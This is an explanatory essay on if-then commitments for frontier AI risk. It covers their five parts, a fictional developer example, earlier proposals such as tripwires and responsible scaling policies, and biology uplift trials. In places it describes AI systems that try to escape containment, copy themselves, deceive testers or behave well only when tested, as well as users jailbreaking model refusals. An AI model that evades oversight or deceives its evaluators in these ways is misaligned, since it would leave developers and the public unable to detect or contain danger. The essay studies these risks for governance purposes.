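# The Parts of an If-Then Commitment for AI Risk

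## What an if-then commitment is and the five parts it needs

An if-then commitment is a rule for developers of artificial intelligence (AI) that comes into force only when a model becomes dangerous in a way the rule describes. If a model meets condition X, protections Y must be in place, and the developer does not proceed until they are. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the example of a model that can coach a novice in making a weapon of mass destruction as condition X. Companies can adopt such rules voluntarily, and governments can impose them by law. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines the term broadly enough to include agreements, company policies and regulations.

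The rules apply to frontier models, the general-purpose systems that match or surpass the most advanced ones in existence. They mostly address catastrophes, such as an attack with a biological weapon, a crippling cyberattack or an AI system that escapes human control. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) set the threshold for a catastrophe at 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in economic costs, which they concede is somewhat arbitrary.

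If-then commitments appeal partly because people can accept them while disagreeing about when AI models will give real help with weapons. Those who think this will happen very soon expect the commitment to bring protections soon, while those who think it will happen much later or never expect little beyond some testing. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that, apart from the expense of designing and running the tests, such commitments need not slow AI development while the condition remains unmet. It also makes sense to write the rule early, because dangerous abilities may appear quickly and some protections take a long time to build. A developer who waits for the danger before choosing the protection may be too late.

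If-then commitments suit dangers that people can foresee and have to prevent. They suit harms that build up from many small incidents less well, and the Carnegie Endowment primer suggests that noticing and reacting may work better for those.

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A careless test makes a model look weaker than it is, so evaluators try to draw out its full ability by using better prompts, giving it tools or training it further on the task. This is called elicitation. A safeguard is any measure that lowers risk. Some safeguards apply at deployment, the point at which customers or the developer's own staff start to use the model. One example is a filter that blocks requests for help with an attack. Other safeguards protect the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model on their own machines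 without the filter and train away its refusals. Companies usually publish their if-then commitments inside a safety framework, a policy on catastrophic risk that also covers matters such as how the company looks for dangers.

### The questions behind each part

An if-then commitment needs five parts: a trigger condition, a determination procedure, a required response, a fallback and a reporting duty. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, makes almost the same division, into limits, evaluation, protections, response and accountability. METR's "accountability" is broader than a reporting duty because it also covers how a company ensures that it follows its own policy.

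The trigger condition is the finding that brings the commitment into force. Its drafters have to choose what to measure and how high to set the level. They usually choose a capability threshold, which describes a level of model ability and is only useful if somebody can check whether a model has reached it. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the standpoint of an imaginary developer, sets one threshold at a 50% success rate on hacking challenges that would take a median expert eight hours.

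The threshold level also needs a justification. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) treats an if-then commitment as a pair of thresholds, one for the danger and one for the strength of the safeguards. It calls for each pair to be based on an account of how the harm would happen, detailed enough to show that safeguards of the stated strength bring the risk below a level the developer has declared acceptable. Without that account, a threshold may be measurable but set at the wrong level.

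A drafter must also decide whether the condition concerns one model or the pace of progress. METR's draft threshold for AI research includes both. It applies if a model succeeds half the time on realistic machine-learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or if the model more than doubles the speed of researchers' work. An evaluator can check the first condition by giving one model a set of tasks. The speed-up is harder to measure because it shows only in the work of a whole company, and several models may have contributed to it.

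The determination procedure specifies who runs the tests and when, who decides from the results whether the condition holds, and who may contest that decision. A model's abilities change during training and again when it gets new tools, so the METR draft schedules light tests at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), after each later phase of training, and before the model gets new tools or a new team of users. It schedules a full assessment before release.

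The burden of proof is easy to overlook, but it probably decides more cases than the threshold does. Most evaluations for catastrophic abilities are easier than the real task, because testers can't let volunteers build and release a working weapon. A model that fails an easy test probably lacks the dangerous ability, provided the elicitation was good. A model that passes may have the ability, or it may have memorised similar problems. The Carnegie Endowment primer accepts that testers will probably never be able to rule the ability out completely. Results will therefore often be ambiguous, so the drafter has to specify in advance whether the developer may proceed unless testers show danger, or must hold back unless it can show safety. A common device is an alert threshold, an earlier test result that warns the capability threshold may be near. The distance between the two is the safety margin.

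The required response, the "then" half, specifies which safeguards must be in place, how strong they must be, and by when. A drafter can list measures ("install a filter"), which are easy to check but also easy to satisfy without reducing the risk. Or the drafter can state an outcome ("a determined user reliably fails to get this help"), which is what people care about but needs its own test. That test is generally red-teaming, in which specialists attack the safeguards and report whether they got through. How strong the safeguards must be depends on the attacker, because security that stops a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service. The deadline depends on the threat. A thief can take the weights as soon as they exist, so the METR draft requires strong security before the developer builds a model that reaches the threshold, but allows most of the safeguards against misuse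 by customers to wait until just before outside release.

The fallback applies when a model gains the dangerous ability before the safeguards are ready. It must state whether release stops, whether training stops, and whether the developer may keep the model. In METR's 2023 guidance, the response depends on which safeguard is missing. If the developer cannot prevent misuse, it does not deploy the model, even internally. If it cannot protect the weights, it secures them as well as it can and develops no more models with that ability. The Carnegie Endowment version is stricter and rules out storing such a model until the security is ready. If the model is already on the market, the METR draft has the developer "restrict, withdraw, or recall" it.

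Somebody may also have the power to waive the fallback. The most disputed waiver is the competitor exception, a clause that loosens the commitment if rivals go ahead without comparable safeguards. Its rationale is that a pause by careful developers might let careless ones take the lead. METR accepts the exception only if the developer has exhausted other ways of preventing the rivals' risks and tells its staff, its board and state authorities outright that its own work is no longer safe. But Stelling and colleagues point out that if each company measures its risk against the others, standards can weaken everywhere at once.

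The reporting duty specifies whom the developer must tell about all this, how soon, and what it may redact. Regulators, outside reviewers and the public need different levels of detail. Some redaction is reasonable, because a full account of a weapons test could help an attacker and developers have trade secrets. But readers can't tell whether redactions are fair, so it matters whether an outsider has seen the full text and can say if they are. The events most worth reporting are the ones a developer would rather handle quietly, such as a late safeguard, a waiver or a change to the commitment.

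### An invented commitment with every part filled in

Alder, a fictional developer, worries that its models could break into computer networks. The example's eight-hour tasks and testing at each doubling follow METR's draft. The other figures are made up.

| Part | Alder's text |
|---|---|
| Trigger condition | A model solves 20 or more of 40 fixed network-intrusion tasks, each of which takes a skilled professional about eight hours. |
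| Determination procedure | An outside tester, free to use tools and extra training, runs the tasks at every doubling of effective compute and again 30 days before any release. If the model solves 14 to 19 tasks, Alder treats the condition as met unless it can show otherwise. A panel of five, two of them outsiders, rules within 14 days. The tester may appeal to the board. |
| Required response | Within 60 days of the ruling, specialists have attacked the safeguards for 500 hours and found no method that gets help with more than 2 of the 40 tasks. An outside audit has also confirmed that a well-funded criminal group could not steal the weights. |
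| Fallback | Until both are done, Alder does not release the model, trains nothing more capable and keeps the weights on offline machines. If the model is already public, Alder withdraws it within 72 hours. Only a unanimous board can waive this, for 30 days at a time. |
| Reporting duty | Alder tells the regulator of every ruling, waiver or change to these terms within 72 hours, and publishes a report within 30 days. It may redact only details that would help an attacker. The tester sees the full text and states publicly whether the redactions are fair. |

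Suppose Alder trains a model that, with good elicitation, solves 24 of the 40 tasks. Under the full text, the panel rules that the condition holds, and the model stays offline and unreleased until the attackers and the auditors have finished. If any one of the five parts were missing, Alder could sell the same model unprotected without breaking its commitment.

### Taking the parts away one at a time

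Suppose the trigger condition were replaced with the phrase "if a model poses an unacceptable cyber risk". The tester would still find that the model solved 24 tasks, but the panel could observe that nobody has yet used the model in an attack and that test networks are simpler than real ones, and rule the risk acceptable. Nobody could use a score to contradict that ruling, because the text would no longer connect any score to the word "unacceptable". Alder could get the same result with a precise trigger by setting it at 40 tasks out of 40.

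Without the determination procedure, the threshold of 20 tasks remains, but Alder decides how to test for it. Two engineers could run the tasks once, with a plain prompt and no tools, and find that the model solves 11. Alder could then truthfully announce that its model scored well below the threshold. It could also run the tests after release, since nothing fixes the date. With no tester, no panel and no appeal, nobody is responsible for asking what the model would have scored with a week of proper elicitation.

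Without the required response, the commitment calls only for "appropriate safeguards". Alder trains the model to refuse any request that mentions hacking, but a user who describes the same job as network maintenance gets full help. Alder considers its safeguards appropriate, so the fallback never takes effect, and the report to the regulator records that the threshold was met and the response completed. Developers may be vague in good faith because they don't yet know which measures will work, and Stelling and colleagues allow that leaving the measures open may be pragmatic. But nobody outside the company can then judge the measures before the danger arrives.

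Without the fallback, Alder can release the model during the 60 days it has after the ruling to finish its safeguards. Shortly before the deadline, it retires the model, deletes the weights and releases a slightly stronger successor, which still has weeks left of its own 60 days. It then replaces the successor in the same way. Alder never misses a deadline, yet it always has an unprotected model on sale that can break into networks.

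If the reporting duty is removed, the other four parts still bind Alder in full, but outsiders can no longer see how Alder uses the discretion those parts leave it. The board could vote unanimously to waive the fallback, release the model, and renew the waiver every 30 days. Or Alder could raise the trigger from 20 tasks to 30 the night before a test, which the remaining text does not prohibit. The complete commitment also allows both moves, but it requires Alder to tell the regulator within 72 hours and the public within 30 days.

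## Tripwires, warning signs and conditional promises before 2024

The idea of stopping when an AI system shows a sign of danger is older than the companies' safety frameworks. Between 2014 and 2023, several people and organisations worked out some of the five parts, often for other purposes. The earliest rules constrained the AI system, and later ones constrained its developers. The 2023 proposals had all five parts, at least loosely, but no developer had to adopt them.

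### Bostrom's tripwires

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described tripwires in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. A tripwire is a mechanism that automatically detects when an AI system tries to get past its limits and responds, typically by shutting the system down. According to *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group on the book, a tripwire can run hidden tests of the system's behaviour, abilities or internal content. Operators can also set up a "honey pot", an opportunity to misbehave that exists only to expose a system that would take it.

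A tripwire has a trigger condition, although the designer still has to decide where the boundary lies. Its determination procedure is stricter than many later ones because no committee can read an ambiguous result favourably. But this only works if a program can check whether the boundary has been crossed. A program can easily detect an attempt to open a forbidden network connection, but it can't as easily detect that a model would be good at teaching someone to build a bomb.

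The shutdown is a fallback, but the tripwire has no required response, because nothing specifies what must change before somebody turns the system on again. The tripwire constrains the AI and not its owner, who could restart it the next morning. The owner doesn't have to report the shutdown either, so outsiders might never learn that the tripwire had gone off. The reading group's notes contain a related criticism, that a shutdown only stalls the danger while somebody less careful builds a system without a tripwire. Later drafters wrote the competitor exception because of the same worry.

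Later commitments kept Bostrom's view of timing almost unchanged. According to a summary for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, people have to put controls in place before a system becomes superintelligent, because afterwards it may be too powerful to control. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer also uses Bostrom's word, calling the trigger condition a "tripwire capability", but it requires the developer to hold back when a model crosses the tripwire, whereas Bostrom's tripwire stops the machine.

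### OpenAI's promise to step aside

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. The company left the specifics of the promise to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

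The Charter's promise binds OpenAI itself, which a tripwire cannot do. But the trigger condition depends on a forecast and on facts about a rival that the rival has reasons to hide. Two honest forecasters could put the rival's odds of success at 30% and 70%, and nobody could settle the matter until the two years had passed. OpenAI would also have to find that the rival was value-aligned, and the Charter gives no test for this. Because the Charter leaves the specifics to case-by-case agreements, OpenAI would work out how to decide whether the condition had been met only when it had the most to lose by applying that procedure.

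The response is also unusual in that it includes no safeguards, because the clause is about the race and not any particular model. Stopping competition is both the required response and the fallback. The clause is nearly the opposite of the competitor exception, under which a rival's progress allows a developer to carry on. The two are compatible on paper, since the Charter clause applies to careful rivals and the exception to careless ones. But the company decides which kind of rival it faces, and it has an obvious interest in judging that rival careless.

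OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause, along with the company's cap on investors' returns, as part of a structure meant to create good incentives and discourage racing. In April 2026 the company published new principles. Index.vn's *OpenAI updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* reports that these leave out stepping aside for another project. The Charter on OpenAI's website still had the clause in June 2026, but it has no rule for announcing or explaining amendments, so outsiders can't tell whether the promise still holds.

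### Canaries and the limits of an indicator

Forecasts of AGI are a poor basis for a trigger condition because experts disagree widely about dates, and surveys do not show who is right or which developments to watch in the meantime. In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) proposed watching for intermediate achievements that would open the way to many others. They called these achievements canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air.

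Their method has three steps. First, researchers collect milestones on the way to some event by asking each expert only about what they know. A machine-learning researcher describes the limits of the methods they use every day, and a psychologist describes human abilities that machines seem to lack. The researchers turn these answers into milestones. Next, the experts draw a causal map, in which an arrow from A to B means that progress on A allows further progress on B. Finally, they look for canaries, which are milestones with many outgoing arrows or bottlenecks that later progress has to pass through.

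One of their examples is voter manipulation. The researchers would interview people who run online influence campaigns, since they know what limits those campaigns. If the interviewees said that targets stop chatting once they notice they are talking to a bot, linguists and machine-learning experts would map the skills a more convincing bot needs. They might pick sentiment analysis (recognising the feeling expressed in a text) as the canary.

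The other illustration concerns AI that matches an average adult at the thinking required for economically relevant tasks. Cremer and Whittlestone drew this map themselves, using the limits that 25 experts had described in interviews. They found three candidate canaries. The first was flexible memory, the ability to store knowledge and reuse it. The second was the ability to reason about things that no image shows directly, such as numbers or intentions. The third was a way of representing information that keeps its features separate, so that a system can recombine them. They presented the map as an example, not as definitive.

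This is careful work on what to measure, which is one half of the trigger condition, but it does not set a level. "Flexible memory" comes without a test score, so researchers could argue for years over whether a model has it. Cremer and Whittlestone favour a low bar for what counts as a canary, because a false alarm only wastes some monitoring effort, while a missed warning could do much more harm. That is sensible for an indicator, but once a warning forces a company to stop work, false alarms become much more disruptive, and a company will agree only to a much higher bar.

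Cremer and Whittlestone wanted canaries to guide monitoring, research funding and public deliberation, and they mention Taiwan's open consultations on technology policy as a model. But they don't specify who must act when a canary appears, what that person must do or by when. Miners didn't need a rule telling them to leave, because they breathed the same air as the bird. A developer whose model passes a milestone has a better product, and other people bear much of the risk. Cremer and Whittlestone saw part of this problem, noting that a good map of the key milestones could also serve as a research plan and speed up the progress it was meant to warn about.

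### Connecting tests to decisions

Whittlestone also co-wrote *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), a 21-author paper that connected warning signs to a developer's decisions. It recommended dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations, which test whether it is inclined to. The paper's examples of dangerous capabilities include cyberattack, deception, acquiring weapons and a model's ability to spread copies of itself.

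They also proposed that developers reading the results should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it acts against its developer's wishes. This rule closes the loophole that the imaginary Alder used when its panel noted that nobody had yet used the model in an attack.

The paper's determination procedure is more thorough than anything in the earlier proposals. Developers would study weaker models before a large training run and try to forecast the results. They would then test the new model at intervals during training, before release (perhaps even before their own engineers use it), and after updates that could raise the risk. In-house teams, outside researchers and independent auditors would all contribute.

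Shevlane and colleagues also explained why such tests can fail. Some abilities appear only at larger scale, so tests of a weaker model may give no warning, which is a problem for the canary method too. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well only then. A developer that trains a model to pass the tests learns nothing when it passes. They compared this to the Volkswagen emissions scandal.

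Shevlane and colleagues argued that "sufficiently concerning" results should lead the developer to delay a training run or pause one already under way. To make this practical, they wrote, the company should have other useful projects ready for the idle computers and avoid firm promises to customers or investors about a particular model's release date. Otherwise the company will face heavy pressure to find the results less concerning.

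They also recommended reporting, but noted that it could backfire. A company that learns from a rival's test results that it is falling behind may rush its own model and cut safety work. They suggested one possible policy, in which developers tell each other when a model passes certain dangerous-capability thresholds, set high enough that passing one reveals little, and share more at deployment.

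The paper includes all five parts in some form but connects them loosely. It uses the phrase "sufficiently concerning" in place of a threshold, and it does not tie its safeguards, which include isolating the model and attacking one's own security to find holes, to particular test results. Google DeepMind (2023) fairly described the work as an early warning system. Several contributors worked at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, but their recommendations did not commit their employers to anything.

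### Two templates from autumn 2023

Another contributor to that paper, Paul Christiano, designed much of the responsible scaling policy framework that METR, then called ARC Evals, proposed in September 2023. METR asked companies to state in advance which observations would show that further scaling was too dangerous under their current protections, and to prepare to pause if they could not improve those protections quickly. "Scaling" included better tools, prompting and additional training as well as larger models. Shevlane and colleagues had already recommended that developers write internal policies for responding to test results. METR described what such a policy should contain, provided sample wording, and wanted interested parties to be able to check that the company was following it.

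METR gave the example of a model that could acquire money and computers, copy itself and adapt to obstacles. Criminals or hostile states could release it as an unusually flexible computer worm, which might become impractical to shut down. METR proposed that developers test for this ability regularly. If it appeared before a developer could secure the model's weights well enough, the developer would confine the model to extremely secure settings, pause further development, or both. For AI that could cause human extinction, METR thought an indefinite pause might be necessary, because adequate protection might depend on scientific advances that can't be scheduled.

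METR's trigger condition includes observations that scaling "strongly might be" unsafe, so a developer must act before there is proof. But METR also worried about tests that constantly raise false alarms, and admitted that nobody yet knew whether evaluators could catch real warning signs without raising false alarms too. It left the thresholds to each company. It expected voluntary promises to be insufficient, and hoped that companies' experience would help regulators write better rules.

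Some readers objected to the name "responsible scaling policy". *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, a LessWrong post, suggests "Conditional Pause Commitments" instead. The choice matters somewhat, because "responsible scaling" emphasises the permission to continue, while "conditional pause" emphasises the duty to stop. The post also quotes Oliver Habryka's complaint that people were confusing METR's ideal with the only real example, Anthropic's policy. Anthropic (2023) put that policy into effect a week before METR published its proposal, and credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. The policy's promise to pause lasted until 2026.

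The British government produced the second template before its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Leading companies published their safety policies at the government's request on 27 October 2023 (UK government, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*). The government issued its own guidance, *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, the same day. The guidance's section on responsible capability scaling covers all five parts and is more precise than METR's overview on three points.

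The thresholds that serve as trigger conditions should include observations so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. This is a good test of a draft, and "sufficiently concerning" fails it. There is also a lower buffer threshold, equivalent to an alert threshold, at which the developer already has to act. The developer has to tell the relevant authorities when a model meets a threshold and which safeguards it proposes. It has to report to them again before deployment, once those safeguards are in place and it has assessed the remaining risk.

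The government doubted that any fixed set of tests could catch every risk, so its guidance also let companies consider expert forecasts and unexpected findings. That is sensible, but observers will agree less often about forecasts than about test scores, a problem that later drafters had to face. The government called the guidance a potential "menu" for companies and said it was not policy that anyone had to enact. Outsiders could still measure a company against it, as Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues did in *Responsible Scaling* when they assessed Anthropic's first policy.

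### Would triggers written in 2020 have gone off by now?

These templates came late. The LessWrong post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment made in 2020 under which developers pause if an AI system shows what looks like deception or misalignment, breaks out of containment in a toy example, or has some degree of agency, the ability to pursue a goal through its own actions. The post argues that AI models have now met all of these conditions or come very close, so companies should pause until safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and the companies have put them fully in place. It gives little weight to whether a model has strictly met each condition, because it holds that companies should stop when a system looks potentially dangerous.

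The writer is mostly right about the facts. Companies now sell agents as ordinary products, and researchers have repeatedly seen models deceive people in tests. The results are more mixed for the documents people actually wrote before 2024. Cremer and Whittlestone's example of a warning sign for voter manipulation has appeared, since current chatbots do sentiment analysis easily, but it would have required only attention and debate. Nobody can say whether the condition in OpenAI's Charter has been met, because nobody has the authority to rule on a rival's chance of success or its values.

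The objection that the writer chose the triggers in hindsight, knowing which ones models had met, is only partly fair. Bostrom had proposed automatic reactions to escape attempts in 2014, so at least that trigger was not invented after the fact. However, his tripwire would have shut down only one system rather than a whole industry.

A better reply is that these triggers do not identify a danger. "Some degree of agentic capabilities" describes both a program that books a restaurant table and one that breaks into a bank. An escape in a toy example may show that a model could escape from a real system, or only that the example was badly built. Triggers without an account of how the harm would happen produce the false alarms that METR feared. They also lose the support of people who doubt the danger, few of whom would have signed the 2020 version.

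The proposal rightly treats suspicion as enough, as do METR's "strongly might be" and the British buffer threshold. But those two apply that caution to a specified danger, so a developer can tell whether it is near the threshold. Almost any capable model would meet a test that requires only looking potentially dangerous. The proposed pause also has no clear end, because it lasts until researchers agree on safeguards, which may never happen. Like Bostrom's shutdown, it is a fallback without a required response.

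The post's other concern is harder to answer. It compares people to a frog that stays in slowly heating water, because each sign of danger seems ordinary by the time it arrives, and they move the line and carry on. A company can likewise raise even a well-drafted threshold whenever a model gets close. Imaginary commitments from 2020 can't prevent this, but real ones can at least expose it if the company publishes the thresholds with their dates, keeps the old versions available and explains every change.

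## The 2024 worked example: a model that can coach a novice in making a weapon

METR proposed the idea in September 2023 under a different name. The phrase "if-then commitments" dates from the following month, when *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) urged major AI companies to lay out the safety measures they would take if they found "specific red-line capabilities" in their systems. *Science* published a later version in 2024 as "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", so the term can easily be misdated to that year.

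The 24 authors meant these commitments to cover the time until regulation arrived. They asked companies to make the commitments detailed and open to independent scrutiny, but did not say what a company should do if its protections were not ready. A company could therefore meet the request by starting work on protections while it went on selling the model. In a separate passage, about exceptionally capable future systems, they wrote that governments must be prepared to pause development until adequate protections are ready.

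Holden Karnofsky, who had helped METR develop responsible scaling policies in 2023, defined if-then commitments in a September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His definition includes both the protections and a delay to deployment, development or both if those protections are late. He then worked through one example in detail. It overlaps with the policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by then, but he wrote his own because a company's text also has to serve commercial and legal purposes.

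### The trigger and its footnotes

Few people know how to make a chemical or biological weapon, and few of those want to. Someone who does know might be able to guide a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. If a model could do this as well as a human expert, everyone with access to it could get this help, and many more people could carry out an attack. Karnofsky adds that strict enough controls on materials might stop even a well-advised novice.

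The trigger condition, or "tripwire capability", is that the model can advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. "Substantial chance" is about as vague as "sufficiently concerning", the phrase Shevlane and colleagues used a year earlier, but Karnofsky makes the condition more specific in footnotes. The actor probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A substantial chance could mean more than 10%.

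That figure applies to a single attempt. If ten such people tried independently, each with a 10% chance, the probability that at least one succeeded would be about 65%. A sensible threshold therefore depends on how many people would try, which Karnofsky does not estimate.

The wording also covers the actor's whole chance of success, including the chance they would have without the model. If 9% of such people would succeed with a search engine and textbooks, and 11% with the model as well, the model meets the condition although it barely helps. Another model that raises the chance from 0.1% to 5% makes success fifty times as likely, yet it falls short of the threshold. Karnofsky's ideal test compares people who have the model with people who don't, so he evidently cares about the chance of success both with and without it. Anyone who borrows his trigger should include both numbers.

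### Two safeguards and a ban on storage

Once a model meets the condition, the developer may deploy it only if a determined actor would reliably fail to get weapon-making advice from it, and may store it only if a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights. Karnofsky specifies these outcomes but not the measures for achieving them.

In 2024 nobody knew how to meet the first requirement. Users could get around models' refusals ("jailbreak" them) with certain patterns of dialogue, and a developer could not fix this simply by training a model to refuse nearly everything. Karnofsky mentions that the developer could also use AI to monitor requests and report harmful ones, or try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. Removal is difficult because the developer has to find all the relevant text before training, and a model trained without that text might be worse at chemistry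 and biology in general.

A dedicated red team, perhaps from outside the company, tests the safeguards by trying to extract the advice, and certifies them only if it fails. This rightly puts the burden of proof on the developer. But the team's failure is weak evidence if it lacked skill or time, and Karnofsky sets no minimum for either. He offers no comparable test of whether the model is protected against theft. Security depends on many practices at once, and a weakness in one can undermine the rest, so he points to guidelines from the research organisation RAND on the protection needed against different kinds of attacker.

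The second requirement is achievable because it covers only terrorists. Karnofsky doubts that any developer can make its security impenetrable to a foreign intelligence service.

A developer that cannot provide these safeguards must not deploy the model or even store it. Taken literally, this rule would require a developer that discovers the ability in a finished model to delete the result of an expensive training run, which gives the developer a strong reason to avoid discovering it. Karnofsky expects the developer to pause earlier, when warning signs show that the tripwire is near. The fallback must therefore mostly take effect before any model meets the trigger condition, which is possible only if the tests give a warning in time.

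### A ladder of tests

Karnofsky ranks the possible tests from the most informative and difficult to the cheapest. In the most informative test, which nobody should run, determined and reasonably talented people without relevant expertise would try to make and release a weapon using basic equipment, the internet, textbooks and the AI model. A control group would try without the model, and the researchers would compare how often each group succeeded.

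In the next-best test, researchers replace the weapon with harmless laboratory tasks that pose similar challenges, focusing on the hardest steps. This is feasible but slow and expensive.

On the third rung, a human expert stands in for a future model. Some novices can message the expert while they work, and others can't. The results don't directly measure any existing model, but they show researchers which steps are hardest and when advice helps most. Researchers can also turn the conversations into quick automated tests, for instance by showing a model a photo of a participant's work and checking whether it diagnoses the problem as the expert did. The experiment also tests the theory behind the commitment, because if novices still fail with the expert's help, an AI adviser of the same quality is less of a threat than Karnofsky supposes.

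The easiest tests are questions about chemistry and biology, which is how companies mostly tested their models in 2024. Answering them is easier than coaching a novice in making a weapon, so the results are reassuring only while models do badly.

That period ended quickly. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) had already argued in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluators cannot establish an upper bound on a model's abilities with current methods, however good the individual test. The grant-maker Open Philanthropy also concluded that capability evaluations were "not on track" for the role people expected them to play.

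### Climbing one rung

Two studies from February 2026 show how much the answer can depend on the rung. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, novices answered biology questions and did related coding tasks on a computer. Access to AI models raised their accuracy from about 5% with only the internet to over 17%.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that used real laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks to complete five tasks without human guidance. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Assessors judged the results without knowing which group a participant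 belonged to.

Only four of the 77 people with AI models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be chance. The models seemed to help with parts of the work, though. People who had them got further at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62.

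Neither group reached Karnofsky's 10%, and the models made little difference to the final result, so the models of mid-2025 probably did not meet his trigger condition. This evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because the participants had at most 156 hours in the laboratory, whereas Karnofsky imagined a determined person with six months and a budget. With so few successes in either group, the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit. Righetti, one of its senior authors, suspects that many participants were slow to learn how to use the models well, since 40% never uploaded an image.

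The trial took a team of four more than a year to set up and run, and cost $1.9 million. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while the participants were working. Righetti therefore proposes separate trials about twice a year to check whether the cheaper tests used for each release can be trusted. Developers would build safeguards beforehand and switch them on if a trial gave a bad result. Righetti accepts that people may face a higher risk for some months between trials, and restricts the proposal to releases that a company can largely reverse.

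Even a clear trial result does not show how much danger a model adds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters predicted that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold improvement. Karnofsky offered his 10% only as an example and did not base it on such an estimate.

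### What the example leaves unspecified

Karnofsky explicitly leaves open how much damage counts as a catastrophe. He gives Covid-19 as one reference point, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths. A template policy from METR suggests a far lower threshold of thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The choice affects the test, because Karnofsky would have the tester use one of the easiest weapons to make among those that could do enough damage. A lower threshold lets easier weapons qualify, so a weaker model meets the trigger condition.

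Karnofsky also doesn't specify who decides whether a model that does well on harmless tasks would give a real attacker a 10% chance of success, and experts will disagree about that. He describes several possible tests, but not which of them is decisive or who rules on an ambiguous result.

The example doesn't set testing dates either. On paper the safeguards are due immediately, since the developer may not store the model without them. In practice the condition takes effect when somebody runs a test, so a developer that tests late also adds the safeguards late. Karnofsky hoped that companies would plan backwards from their own forecasts and hire security and safety staff years ahead. Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, likewise values these policies as a roadmap for keeping protections in step with progress, but a roadmap can't make a reluctant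 company act sooner.

Karnofsky treats enforcement as a separate question and describes what companies had offered so far, such as informing the board and commissioning outside audits. His example doesn't require a developer to report that its model meets the condition, so the developer could store the model on an ordinary server without telling anyone. Outsiders would then learn of the breach only through a leak.

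### Six candidate triggers

Three months later, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Karnofsky (2024) proposed five criteria for deciding which abilities deserve a tripwire. Companies had published their own tripwires with little explanation of how they had chosen them.

The ability must be part of a plausible account of how harm would happen. The protections must be difficult to put in place, because a developer can adopt easy ones as soon as the risk looks credible. The potential damage must be very high, which Karnofsky defines as a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. The description must be clear enough to guide the design of a demanding test. The ability must also be one that might appear relatively soon, which mostly limits the list to things that some human experts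 can already do from a computer.

The damage criterion rules out many candidates, because Karnofsky asks what would happen after society reacted. An AI system that is good at fraud might cause losses at first, but banks would then spend more on detection, perhaps using the same technology, and might stop the losses before they grew very large.

He ended up with six abilities, and proposed a test for each.

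| Ability | Hardest practical test | Karnofsky on the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Advising a novice on a basic chemical or biological weapon | Novices attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty | Trillions of dollars are plausible |
| Bringing the weapons programmes of several moderately resourced states up to the level of a top expert team in 2023 | People with some expertise attempt harmless tasks that normally need top experts | Possibly much worse than a natural pandemic |
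| Raising such a state's hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Hackers of middling rank attack organisations that have agreed to it | Hard to estimate, and a weaker case than some others |
| Finding or exploiting valuable software flaws dramatically faster | Flaw-hunters use the model and measure whether they speed up | Perhaps tens of billions of dollars a year, also a weaker case |
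| Making professional persuasion far more cost-effective | Persuasion experts try to beat the best known cost per changed vote | Difficult to quantify |
| Doing the work of a top company's AI research teams, or dramatically speeding up AI progress | Models attempt real research tasks, and developers track the pace of progress | Speculative, but with extreme stakes |

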